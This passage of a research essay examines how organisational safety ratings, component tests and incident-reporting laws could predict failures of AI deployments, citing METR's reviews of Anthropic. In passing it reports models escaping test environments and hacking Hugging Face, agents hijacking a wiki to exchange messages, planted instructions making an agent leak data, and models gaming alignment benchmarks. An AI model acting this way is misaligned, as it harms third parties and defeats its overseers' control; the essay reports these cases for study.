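The most detailed findings so far come from METR's work at Anthropic, which began in August, before Anthropic announced the employee-like access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Brinsa's summary, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a rate of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

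Faster development could leave less time to test each model, but METR did not measure whether it had. Its finding therefore describes a possible cause of failures but does not yet help predict which release will fail.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It therefore gave component tests more weight than the report's weak argument, which was an organisational warning sign.

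In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, this time for the models Anthropic had in mid-July. But METR thought these models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public version of the report said that AI was speeding up research by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version called a higher figure plausible. An outsider who rated Anthropic from its public documents alone would have missed this doubt.

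Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The chair of a British parliamentary committee asked for the full report, and Anthropic declined. Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, then asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

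Some critics doubt that such evaluators can restrain a company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small, that it has close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed the social ties, and its criticism of the February report shows that it will publish unwelcome findings. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can only report what it sees and cannot force changes as a bank supervisor can.

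Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not make standard claims about risk that anyone could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Organisational measures might be easier to audit than a model's honesty, which is hard to prove. For example, an evaluator with access to the records could easily check how many days a company spent testing a model.

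### Requirements and ratings for organisations

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals directly with how companies are run. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assign clear responsibility for severe risks, give those responsible enough resources, and promote a healthy risk culture. The Code lists signs of such a culture, including anonymous surveys showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, and internal reporting channels that people use and managers act on. The retailer's unanswered ticket would count against it under the second sign.

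Such a survey would closely resemble a safety-climate survey. But the Code sets no minimum score, and signatories use tiers defined mainly by a model's capabilities to judge whether its risk is acceptable. A company with alarming survey results would have broken its commitment to promote a good culture, but the results would not automatically stop a release.

Some regulators make approval of driverless cars depend partly on how the manufacturer is organised. Under EU rules adopted in 2022, a manufacturer seeking approval for a fully automated vehicle must show that it has a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding hazards, assigning responsibility and learning from incidents. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that Uber finish setting one up. The EU requirement could keep a company without such a system off the road, but it cannot help rank the manufacturers that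 have one.

Outside groups also grade AI companies. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, surveys developers about their safety practices and publishes an AI Safety Index. In July 2025 it graded seven companies on areas including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+.

Nobody appears to have checked the grades against later incidents, and seven companies would be too few for a convincing test. The ranking by grade would need a correlation of about 0.79 with the ranking by incidents to be statistically significant, far higher than the correlations between safety climate and later injuries. Wider use would also tend to bring more reported incidents, as with medical recalls. The index includes results from tests of models, so even a strong correlation would not show that the organisational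 part of the grade was responsible for it.

Survey answers can also omit important differences. OpenAI told the Institute that outsiders, including METR, had tested its model o3 before release. But TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had less time with o3 than with an earlier model, o1. Both releases would get the same score on a yes-or-no question about outside testing.

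### When a rating changes the decision

Suppose that a system fails with probability p, that a failure would cause a loss L, and that deploying now brings a benefit B compared with waiting. Someone who cares about the average result should deploy if:

p × L < B, or equivalently p < B / L

Suppose launching before the holiday sale is worth $100,000 to the retailer and a leak would cost $2 million. The loss is 20 times the benefit, so the retailer should launch only if the probability of a leak is below 5%.

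In the earlier example of 10,000 organisations, a system that passed the poor test had a 2.5% risk if it came from a strong organisation and 10.8% if it came from a weak one. If the maximum acceptable risk is 5%, a decision-maker should release the first and hold the second, although their test results are identical. Without the organisation's rating, the risk after a pass is 6.5%, so the decision-maker should hold both.

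The same numbers show how much each kind of information is worth. The last column is the total benefit of the released systems minus the expected losses, in units of B:

| Information used | Systems released | Expected failures | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Organisational rating | 5,000 | 148 | 2,050 |
| Poor test and rating | 4,450 | 113 | 2,195 |
| Good test | 7,600 | 144 | 4,715 |
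| Good test and rating | 7,600 | 144 | 4,715 |

The rating is worth a lot when the test is poor but adds nothing when the test is good, because every system that passes a good test is below 5% and every system that fails is above it, whoever built it. A better test would be worth more than twice as much as a perfect rating. Combined with the poor test, a rating that is right only 80% of the time brings a net benefit of about 790, compared with 2,195 for a perfect rating.

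This changes with the stakes. If the loss is 50 times the benefit, the threshold falls to 2%. After a pass on the good test, the risk is 2.8% at a weak organisation and 1.2% at a strong one, so the rating matters again. If the loss is 10,000 times the benefit, the threshold is 0.01%, and even a sound system in this example is too risky, so no rating could justify a launch. The company would have to make the system safer or limit the damage it could do, for instance by launching the retailer's agent without outgoing email.

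The answer also depends on whose losses count. If customers bear half the cost of a leak and the retailer ignores their share, its risk threshold doubles from 5% to 10%. It would then launch after a pass on the poor test alone, when the risk is still 6.5% and it should wait.

### Choosing between one company's models

A company-wide rating cannot help a company choose between its own models. Gangwar reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026 and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the same month. Any rating of OpenAI as a whole would have been practically the same for all four models, so OpenAI needed information about the individual models to decide which one to hold back.

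A company-wide rating is more useful to people who deal with several companies, such as a customer choosing a supplier or a regulator deciding which trucking companies or nuclear plants to inspect. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* fits this use because it assesses the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a single month and isn't tied to any release.

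Measures of how a company prepared a particular release could help with both kinds of choice. One such measure is the share of planned testing that staff completed. The retailer, for example, planned two weeks of tests with hostile pages and did none. This share is a better measure than the number of days spent testing, because a careful company will spend longer testing a model it thinks is dangerous, so long testing could look like a sign of trouble.

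Another candidate is the number of safety concerns that staff or testers had raised about a release and that nobody had answered by the day of the decision. The retailer had at least one. A count of zero may mean that people were satisfied or that they were afraid to speak. Comparing the count with an anonymous survey would help distinguish the two.

A company could also count changes made to the model, its instructions or its tools after the last full round of tests. Each one makes the test results a less reliable guide to the product users will get. Frequent edits helped predict defects in some of the software studies, and these late changes may do the same.

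All three measures are closer to the failure than a company's general culture, which fits Reason's later emphasis on closer factors. They are still organisational because they describe how people prepared the release rather than how the model performed.

### Objections to organisational ratings

Companies may learn to improve a rating without becoming safer. If a regulator counts unanswered objections, managers can answer each one with a dismissive line or discourage staff from filing them. Evaluators could reduce such gaming by reading a random sample of objections and asking the people who filed them whether the answers were adequate. Component tests have the same weakness, as Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught a model to do well on alignment benchmarks.

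Ratings may also favour large companies, which can afford a safety department and well-written policies. A start-up with eight employees might handle every concern informally and still score badly for having no reporting channel. Measuring what happened to concerns would be fairer than checking for a formal channel. Small companies' scores would still be uncertain, as in trucking, because there would be few releases to base them on.

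Organisations can also change faster than their ratings. Safety-climate scores seem to become less informative within months, and an annual grade might have to cover many releases, since OpenAI had three launches in September 2026. Repeating the measurements for each release would solve most of this problem but would mean more work for the company and its evaluators.

Even if organisational measures predict failures poorly, the conditions they describe may be the best things to fix. In the example of 10,000 organisations, about 782 systems would fail if everyone deployed. If the difference in flaws was due to how the organisations worked, bringing every weak one up to the standard of the strong ones would reduce that to 295. Yet the rating is a poor guide to any single system, because 87% of the weak organisations' systems do not fail. Similarly, a rule that a named person must answer every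 safety objection before launch could be worth adopting even if its absence predicts failure poorly. It would take the retailer very little effort and might well have stopped the leak.

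## Studies that could decide the question

The retailer could adopt that rule tomorrow, but no good evidence shows how many failures such a rule prevents, or whether companies without it have more failures. Researchers could get this evidence in several ways, which differ in how long they take and what they can show.

### Matching failures with successes

A case-control study starts with deployments that failed and finds similar ones that did not. Researchers might take 100 customer-service agents that leaked data and match each with an agent that launched in the same quarter, did the same job and handled about as many conversations. For all 200, they would collect documents that existed on launch day, such as test reports, tickets and approvals. Reviewers who did not know which agents had failed would then use these documents to rate each organisation and record each agent's component test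 results. If unanswered warnings were equally common in both groups, they would not help predict failure.

This design suits rare failures because it starts with failures that have already happened. In the earlier example of 10,000 organisations, weak organisations built 81% of the systems that failed and 47% of those that did not. A study of about 30 failed systems and 30 that did not fail would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It would need hardly any more systems if failures were ten times rarer.

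Matching agents within the same company would hide any effect of its safety culture, because the agents share it. The main weakness is that records are more likely to survive after a failure. After a leak, lawyers and investigators search the archives and preserve what they find, while a company without a leak may have deleted its old tickets. Coders could then find more warnings before the failures only because more records survived.

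### Forecasts registered at release

A prospective cohort avoids this by collecting the records at release. Researchers would enrol several thousand deployments and record organisational measures and component test results on launch day. They would then estimate each deployment's probability of failing within a year three times, using the organisational measures, the test results, and both together, and register the forecasts with a third party. A year later, judges who had not seen the forecasts would decide which deployments had failed. Researchers would have to derive the forecasting formulas from earlier releases, because random splits made the software models look more accurate than they were.

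The main weakness of this design is that companies act on test results. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after it did badly in tests, so the study would have excluded a model with one of the clearest warnings. Most of the remaining deployments would have good test results, making tests look less informative than they are. Companies do not seem to hold back releases because of organisational measures, so this problem would affect those measures less and bias the comparison in their favour. Researchers could at least report how many releases companies had held back and why.

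### A change introduced in random order

Neither of these designs shows whether changing an organisation prevents failures. To test that, 40 product teams could adopt a rule that a named person must answer every safety objection before launch, with four teams starting each month in random order. Each month, researchers would compare failures per million uses between teams that had adopted the rule and teams still waiting, which controls for changes that affect every team, such as a new model. Running the same component tests on every release could also show whether any drop in failures came from fewer flaws in the system or from something else.

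This is the best of these designs for learning about prevention, but it does not test forecasting. A rule that protects people who object may also encourage them to report failures, so reported failures could rise even as the systems became safer. Researchers should therefore count failures from system logs or customers' complaints, which depend less on what staff are willing to report.

### Sealed hazard analyses

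The nuclear industry's blind trials of STPA used events that had already happened. A forward-looking version would have two teams analyse the same system before deployment. One would use STPA and include the managers among the controllers, while the other would work from component tests and FMEA. Each team would list only the 20 failures it considered most likely, so that neither could win by listing everything. A third party would seal the lists for a year. Judges who did not know which team had written each entry would then compare the entries with the failures that had occurred.

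Each entry would have to name the action, the circumstances and the harm, because one as vague as "the agent misuses data" would match almost any leak.

A harder problem is that analysts who found a serious hazard would be ethically obliged to tell the company rather than keep their prediction sealed while customers got hurt. The company might then fix the flaw and so prevent the predicted failure. Researchers could count such flaws separately if someone confirmed they were real by reproducing them on a test system. The study would also need many systems, because most would have few failures or none in a year.

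### Scoring the forecasts

A common way to score a forecast is:

score = log₂ q

Here q is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of a 12.7% risk of failure scores −2.98 if the system fails and −0.20 if it does not. Researchers average the scores over all deployments, and the average closest to zero is the best. Forecasters can expect their best average score by stating the probability they believe.

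To compare two kinds of information, researchers can measure how much the average score improves when they add one to the other. In the example of 10,000 organisations, the improvements are:

| | Rating added to test | Test added to rating |
|---|---|---|
| Test with 30% sensitivity | 0.024 | 0.007 |
| Test with 90% sensitivity | 0.009 | 0.075 |

The organisational rating contributes more than three times as much as the poor test, but only about a ninth as much as the good one.

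Forecasts should also be calibrated, which means that about 10% of the deployments given a 10% risk of failure should fail. A forecaster who doubles every risk still ranks the deployments correctly, but someone who uses those forecasts to reject any risk above 5% would hold back systems whose true risk was only 3%.

Finally, researchers should count the losses that wrong decisions would have caused. If a failure does 20 times as much harm as a launch does good, releasing a system that fails causes a net loss of 19 times the launch's benefit, while holding back a sound system loses that benefit once. A forecast is then worth following if it holds back fewer than 19 sound systems for every failure it prevents. Researchers should choose the ratio of harm to benefit before they see the results and repeat the calculation for several ratios, because the rating was worthless at some levels of acceptable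 risk and valuable at others.

### Results that would count against each view

If component tests predicted failures in later releases as well as organisational measures did, that would count against the claim that systemic causes predict failures better. A weaker claim is that adding organisational measures to component tests improves the forecasts. To test it, researchers should decide in advance how much the forecast score must improve. If the improvement were smaller than that and the phased rollout left the failure rate unchanged, there would be little reason to give organisational measures weight in deployment decisions.

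The opposite view, that component tests are the better guide, would be seriously weakened if organisational forecasts predicted failures better than the best tests companies could make. Outperforming careless tests would show only that those tests were poorly done. The view would also be weakened if the STPA team's sealed lists anticipated many real failures that the component team's lists had missed.

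A simpler forecast might be more accurate than one based on either systemic or proximate causes. Past records were hard to beat in forecasting chatbot misbehaviour, and they may have predicted fires at chemical plants as well as a survey did. Any study should therefore include a third forecast, based only on a company's previous failures and how heavily people use its system.

Organisational measures might also predict failures in the cohort even though changing the organisation prevented none in the rollout. The measures would then be useful only for choosing which organisations to inspect.

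### How many deployments a study needs

A study that finds no difference counts against neither view if it was too small to detect one. To compare failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of deployments needed in each group is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With the example's rates of 12.7% at weak organisations and 2.95% at strong ones:

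n = 7.84 × 0.1395 / 0.0095 ≈ 115

If both rates were ten times lower, each group would need about 1,280 deployments. The expected total is about 20 failures in either study, which suggests that the number of failures matters most.

But this only shows that weak organisations fail more often. Comparing two predictors can take far more data, because the only informative failures are those that one predictor flags and the other misses. When the rating and the poor test each flagged 1,350 of the 10,000 systems, the test caught 218 failures and the rating 171. A study would need roughly 800 failures, or about 10,000 deployments, to have an 80% chance of detecting which was better. The good test beats the rating so clearly that about 300 deployments would be enough.

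### Why frontier laboratories are too few

About a dozen companies develop the most capable models. Suppose six were weak, six were strong, and each made one release. A statistically significant result would require at least five of the weak companies, and none of the strong ones, to fail. At a 12.7% failure rate, five or more of six companies would fail in about one in 5,600 studies.

Following the same companies for many releases helps less than it seems to, because releases from one company share managers, money and habits. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two releases from the same company, m releases from each of 12 companies are worth only this many independent ones:

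12m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

This never exceeds 12/ρ, however large m becomes. With a correlation of only 0.05, the limit is 240, which is barely enough for the two groups of 115 and less than a tenth of the 2,560 deployments needed at the lower failure rates. The companies also differ in size, wealth and number of users, and 12 cases are too few to separate the effects of those differences from the effect of how well each company is run.

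Researchers should instead study individual deployments at the thousands of hospitals, banks and retailers that build on these models. Many of these deployments use the same model, so one flaw could cause failures at hundreds of companies at once, and researchers could not treat those failures as independent. The developers can still contribute data on measures that vary between releases, such as the share of planned testing that staff completed.

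### Near misses

Counting near misses could make a study much smaller. If agents nearly leak a record about ten times as often as they actually leak one, each group would need roughly 115 deployments instead of 1,280.

Studying near misses helps only if they have the same causes as serious failures. BP's falling injury rate gave false reassurance about explosions because preventing explosions takes different precautions. At the retailer, most near misses might be emails that a filter blocks because a customer mistyped an address, while the serious leaks come from planted instructions. A predictor of typing errors would then do very well in a study of near misses but be useless for forecasting serious leaks. Researchers can check whether deployments with more near misses later have serious failures more often. That check requires data on some serious failures, so near misses cannot replace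 them entirely.

A count of near misses may also mislead, since a careful company may report more of them than a careless one. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, though other high-risk industries have such systems. Automatic logs would reduce dependence on staff reports, but they are incomplete too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents.

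### What the new laws record

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted incident-reporting rules specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025. The European and Californian rules are the most relevant here, and most of what they collect has the same gap as the public databases: it leaves out deployments that went well. By late 2026, the main sources were:

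| Source | Status | Asks about causes | Covers deployments without incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU reports on high-risk systems | Mostly delayed until December 2027 or later | Yes | No |
| EU register of high-risk systems | Depends on the same delayed rules | No | Yes |
| EU reports on general-purpose models | In force | Yes, including root causes | No |
| California incident reports | In force | No | No |
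| California summaries of internal risk | In force | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Companies' own records | Private | Varies | Yes |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report and investigate serious incidents and take corrective action. They must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. But the EU has postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

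The same law provides for a register of high-risk systems in the first group, most of it public and machine-readable. Researchers could draw their comparison group from it, because it will list systems whether or not they fail. They would still have to collect the organisational measures and test results themselves. The register may also miss many older systems at first. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market by December 2027 come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them.

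For general-purpose models, the Code of Practice already requires more. Signatories must report the chain of events and a root cause analysis, with a first report within 2 to 15 days and a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025). OpenAI has filed at least one report with the European Commission, about agents that took over a dormant German wiki to exchange messages (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). A case-control study could draw its failures from such reports, but it would need another source for its successes.

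California's SB 53 requires much less. According to the text of the law at Counsel Stack, an incident report must include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary, but it will be anonymised and aggregated, so outsiders could not link an incident to how a particular company works.

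None of the best-known incidents of 2026 triggered a report under SB 53 either (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In July, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois (Ziosi 2026, *Trust but Verify*). New York has adopted California's definition of an incident, so its law would presumably have missed these cases too.

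Two other parts of California's system could be more useful to researchers, because they do not depend on anything going wrong. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). The state has also passed laws on independent organisations that assess AI systems and on a register of AI auditors. If auditors asked every client the same questions, their files would contain organisational measures for systems that later failed and for those that did not. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations to make independent testing mandatory and widen incident reporting, but these are not yet law.

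### Company records

Companies already hold much of the data a cohort study needs, including test results, tickets, launch approvals and logs, both for releases that went well and for those that did not. Officials have begun to demand some of these records. California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over incidents involving its models (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*), and the EU's AI Office reportedly asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for documents on their security practices and incident response (Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026)). But these demands followed incidents and concern only a few developers, so they will not produce a comparison group.

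Companies are also unlikely to volunteer evidence that they rushed to someone who can fine them. Wei and Heim write that reporting systems rarely work both for learning from incidents and for punishing those responsible. They describe how American aviation separates the two by having the Federal Aviation Administration regulate airlines while NASA, which does not regulate them, runs the voluntary reporting system and can promise anonymity. A similar body for AI could collect launch records from thousands of companies and publish only pooled results.

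A company that makes several hundred releases a year could begin without waiting for such a body. On each launch day, it would need to save the release's test results and its number of unanswered safety objections, then add any failures a year later.
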